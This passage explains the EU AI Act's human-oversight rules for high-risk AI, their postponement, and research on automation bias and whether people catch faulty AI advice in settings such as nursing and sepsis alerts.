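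- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

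The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the organisation must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use of the system if using it may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

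These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready and the rest were still in development.

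The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore keep using an old recruitment tool with known faults without meeting the oversight requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The new law also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this.

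Requiring awareness of automation bias probably won't be enough to prevent it. When Skitka taught people about the typical errors it causes, they followed fewer wrong instructions, but still more than two of the six. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act places too much responsibility on developers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the conditions of its use cause the bias. For instance, a developer can warn nurses about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has to watch.

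The requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" could be more demanding. The most direct evidence of effective oversight would be a test of whether people catch wrong advice. If they perform as badly as the participants in the Ohio State study, the right to override the system provides little protection, because people have to recognise that a prediction is wrong before they can override it.

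### Does human oversight catch faulty advice?

Evidence from real workplaces is still scarce. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (2026) reviewed 13 reports on AI systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. Only two studied nurses using the AI in live work, and none evaluated who was accountable, or what redress was available, after an AI error.

Laboratory results from 2026 are mostly discouraging. For example, people who judged used-car prices overrode fewer than half of the AI's wrong recommendations. The clearest successes come from slightly older studies, such as Manzey's, in which students rarely accepted a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the aid fail.

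Some evidence from hospitals is also encouraging. The 2025 review of AI in intensive care describes a study of another sepsis warning system, TREWS, which covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. This suggests that clinicians working with a good aid can help patients, although the patients whose alerts got a quick response may have differed from the others in other ways. The study provides little evidence about whether clinicians would catch wrong alerts.

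The Michigan nurses are a better example of working oversight, since their complaints led the hospital to pause the alerts. They had noticed a pattern over many patients, which is easier than recognising that a single prediction is wrong. Suppose an aid's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. A nurse who learns the outcomes of ten cases will see two errors on average instead of one, but she already had a 26% chance of seeing two or more at the old rate. A hospital that reviews 500 cases will typically see about 100 errors instead of 50, a difference far too large to be chance. Managers who leave oversight to individual users therefore rely on the people with the least evidence that the aid has changed.
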